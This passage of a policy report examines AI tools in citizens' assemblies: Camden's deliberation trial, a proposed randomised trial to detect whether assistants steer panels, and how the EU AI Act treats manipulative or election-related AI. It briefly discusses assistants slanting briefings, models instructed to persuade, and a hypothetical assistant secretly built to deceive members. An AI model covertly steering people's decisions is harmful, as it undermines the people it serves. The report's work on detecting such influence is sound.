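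The trial also showed how a voting platform can affect a result without any AI favouring an option. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that the project team condensed 142 actions suggested by panel members to 71. Groups then used PSi to discuss and vote on these in four ten-minute rounds, with the least popular dropped each time. A group that covered all 71 would have had about 34 seconds for each, and in practice each participant discussed only some of them. The council calls the resulting ranking premature and has more confidence in the panel's ranking of ten broader priorities.

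The panel held its final sessions entirely on Zoom, with human facilitators. Members drafted, amended and voted on a set of expectations for residents, care workers, the council and others. They had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and every group of expectations received at least 83%. In the survey afterwards, 97% said they had enough information and 93% thought the outcome reflected the discussion fairly. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether AI changed a group's decision, and Camden had no comparison panel that worked without the tools. The trial is therefore much better evidence about whether people can use these tools than about whether the tools steer them.

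Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes groups that ran their own discussions while software nudged people who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their ideas, though one said that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous.

In its report to the borough's cabinet, also called *We Care* (2026), the council says it still prefers in-person or hybrid participation. It credits outreach and community organisations for the large turnout, and wants future tools to be customisable, open-source and tested with users where possible. Open-source tools would make it easier for outsiders to inspect the instructions and repeat the analysis.

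### A trial that an organiser could run

Comparison panels would provide the evidence about steering that Camden lacked. Before an assembly meets, its organiser could recruit extra residents by the same lottery and put them in panels of eight. The organiser would randomly assign some panels one assistant, others an assistant from a different developer, and the rest only the written briefing and human experts, keeping everything else the same.

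Members would rate the proposals privately before the briefing, after it, and after the discussion. They would also answer factual questions, list the reasons for their view, and say how satisfied they were. People who don't know which assistant each panel had would then compare the panels' recommendations. The organiser should publish the planned comparisons beforehand, because with enough proposals some differences will appear by chance.

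If panels using the two assistants reach different conclusions, at least one assistant has probably influenced the result in a way that depends on the model. If they reach the same conclusion but differ from the panels without AI, members may have learned more, or both assistants may have the same slant. The factual questions and the lists of reasons would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, a shift among members who learned no more than members without AI and who list only harms would suggest a shared slant.

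The number of panels matters more than the number of people, because members of a panel influence each other. Suppose the average ratings of panels under the same conditions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. With $n$ panels in each condition, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$2.8\times 10\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

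| Panels per condition | People in total | Detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 240 | 12.5 points |
| 40 | 960 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 2,400 | 4.0 points |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models instructed to persuade shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average, so a trial with ten panels per condition could easily miss even deliberate persuasion. Taking members' first ratings into account would make the trial more sensitive, but a single organiser could still rule out only large effects. Organisers who ran the same trial with the same assistants and similar questions could combine their results.

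### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might cover an assistant that an organiser had secretly designed to deceive members, if it caused harm, but would be much harder to apply to an unnoticed slant in an honest briefing.

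The Act also sets extra requirements for systems it treats as high-risk, including those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

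The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are due in final form by the end of 2026. Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if it is intended to influence voters, and being able to influence them is not enough. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes as high-risk a chatbot that a political group builds to persuade voters to support a policy, and an application that recommends parties to individual voters. It does not include a neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote.

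None of the examples is a citizens' assembly. Assembly members vote on advice to a government, not in an election or referendum, so an assistant that only informs them would probably not be high-risk. That could change if an assembly met before a referendum and its organiser used AI to persuade the wider public to follow its recommendation. A persuasive chatbot that a campaign group offered to assembly members would probably not be high-risk either, unless the group also aimed it at voters.
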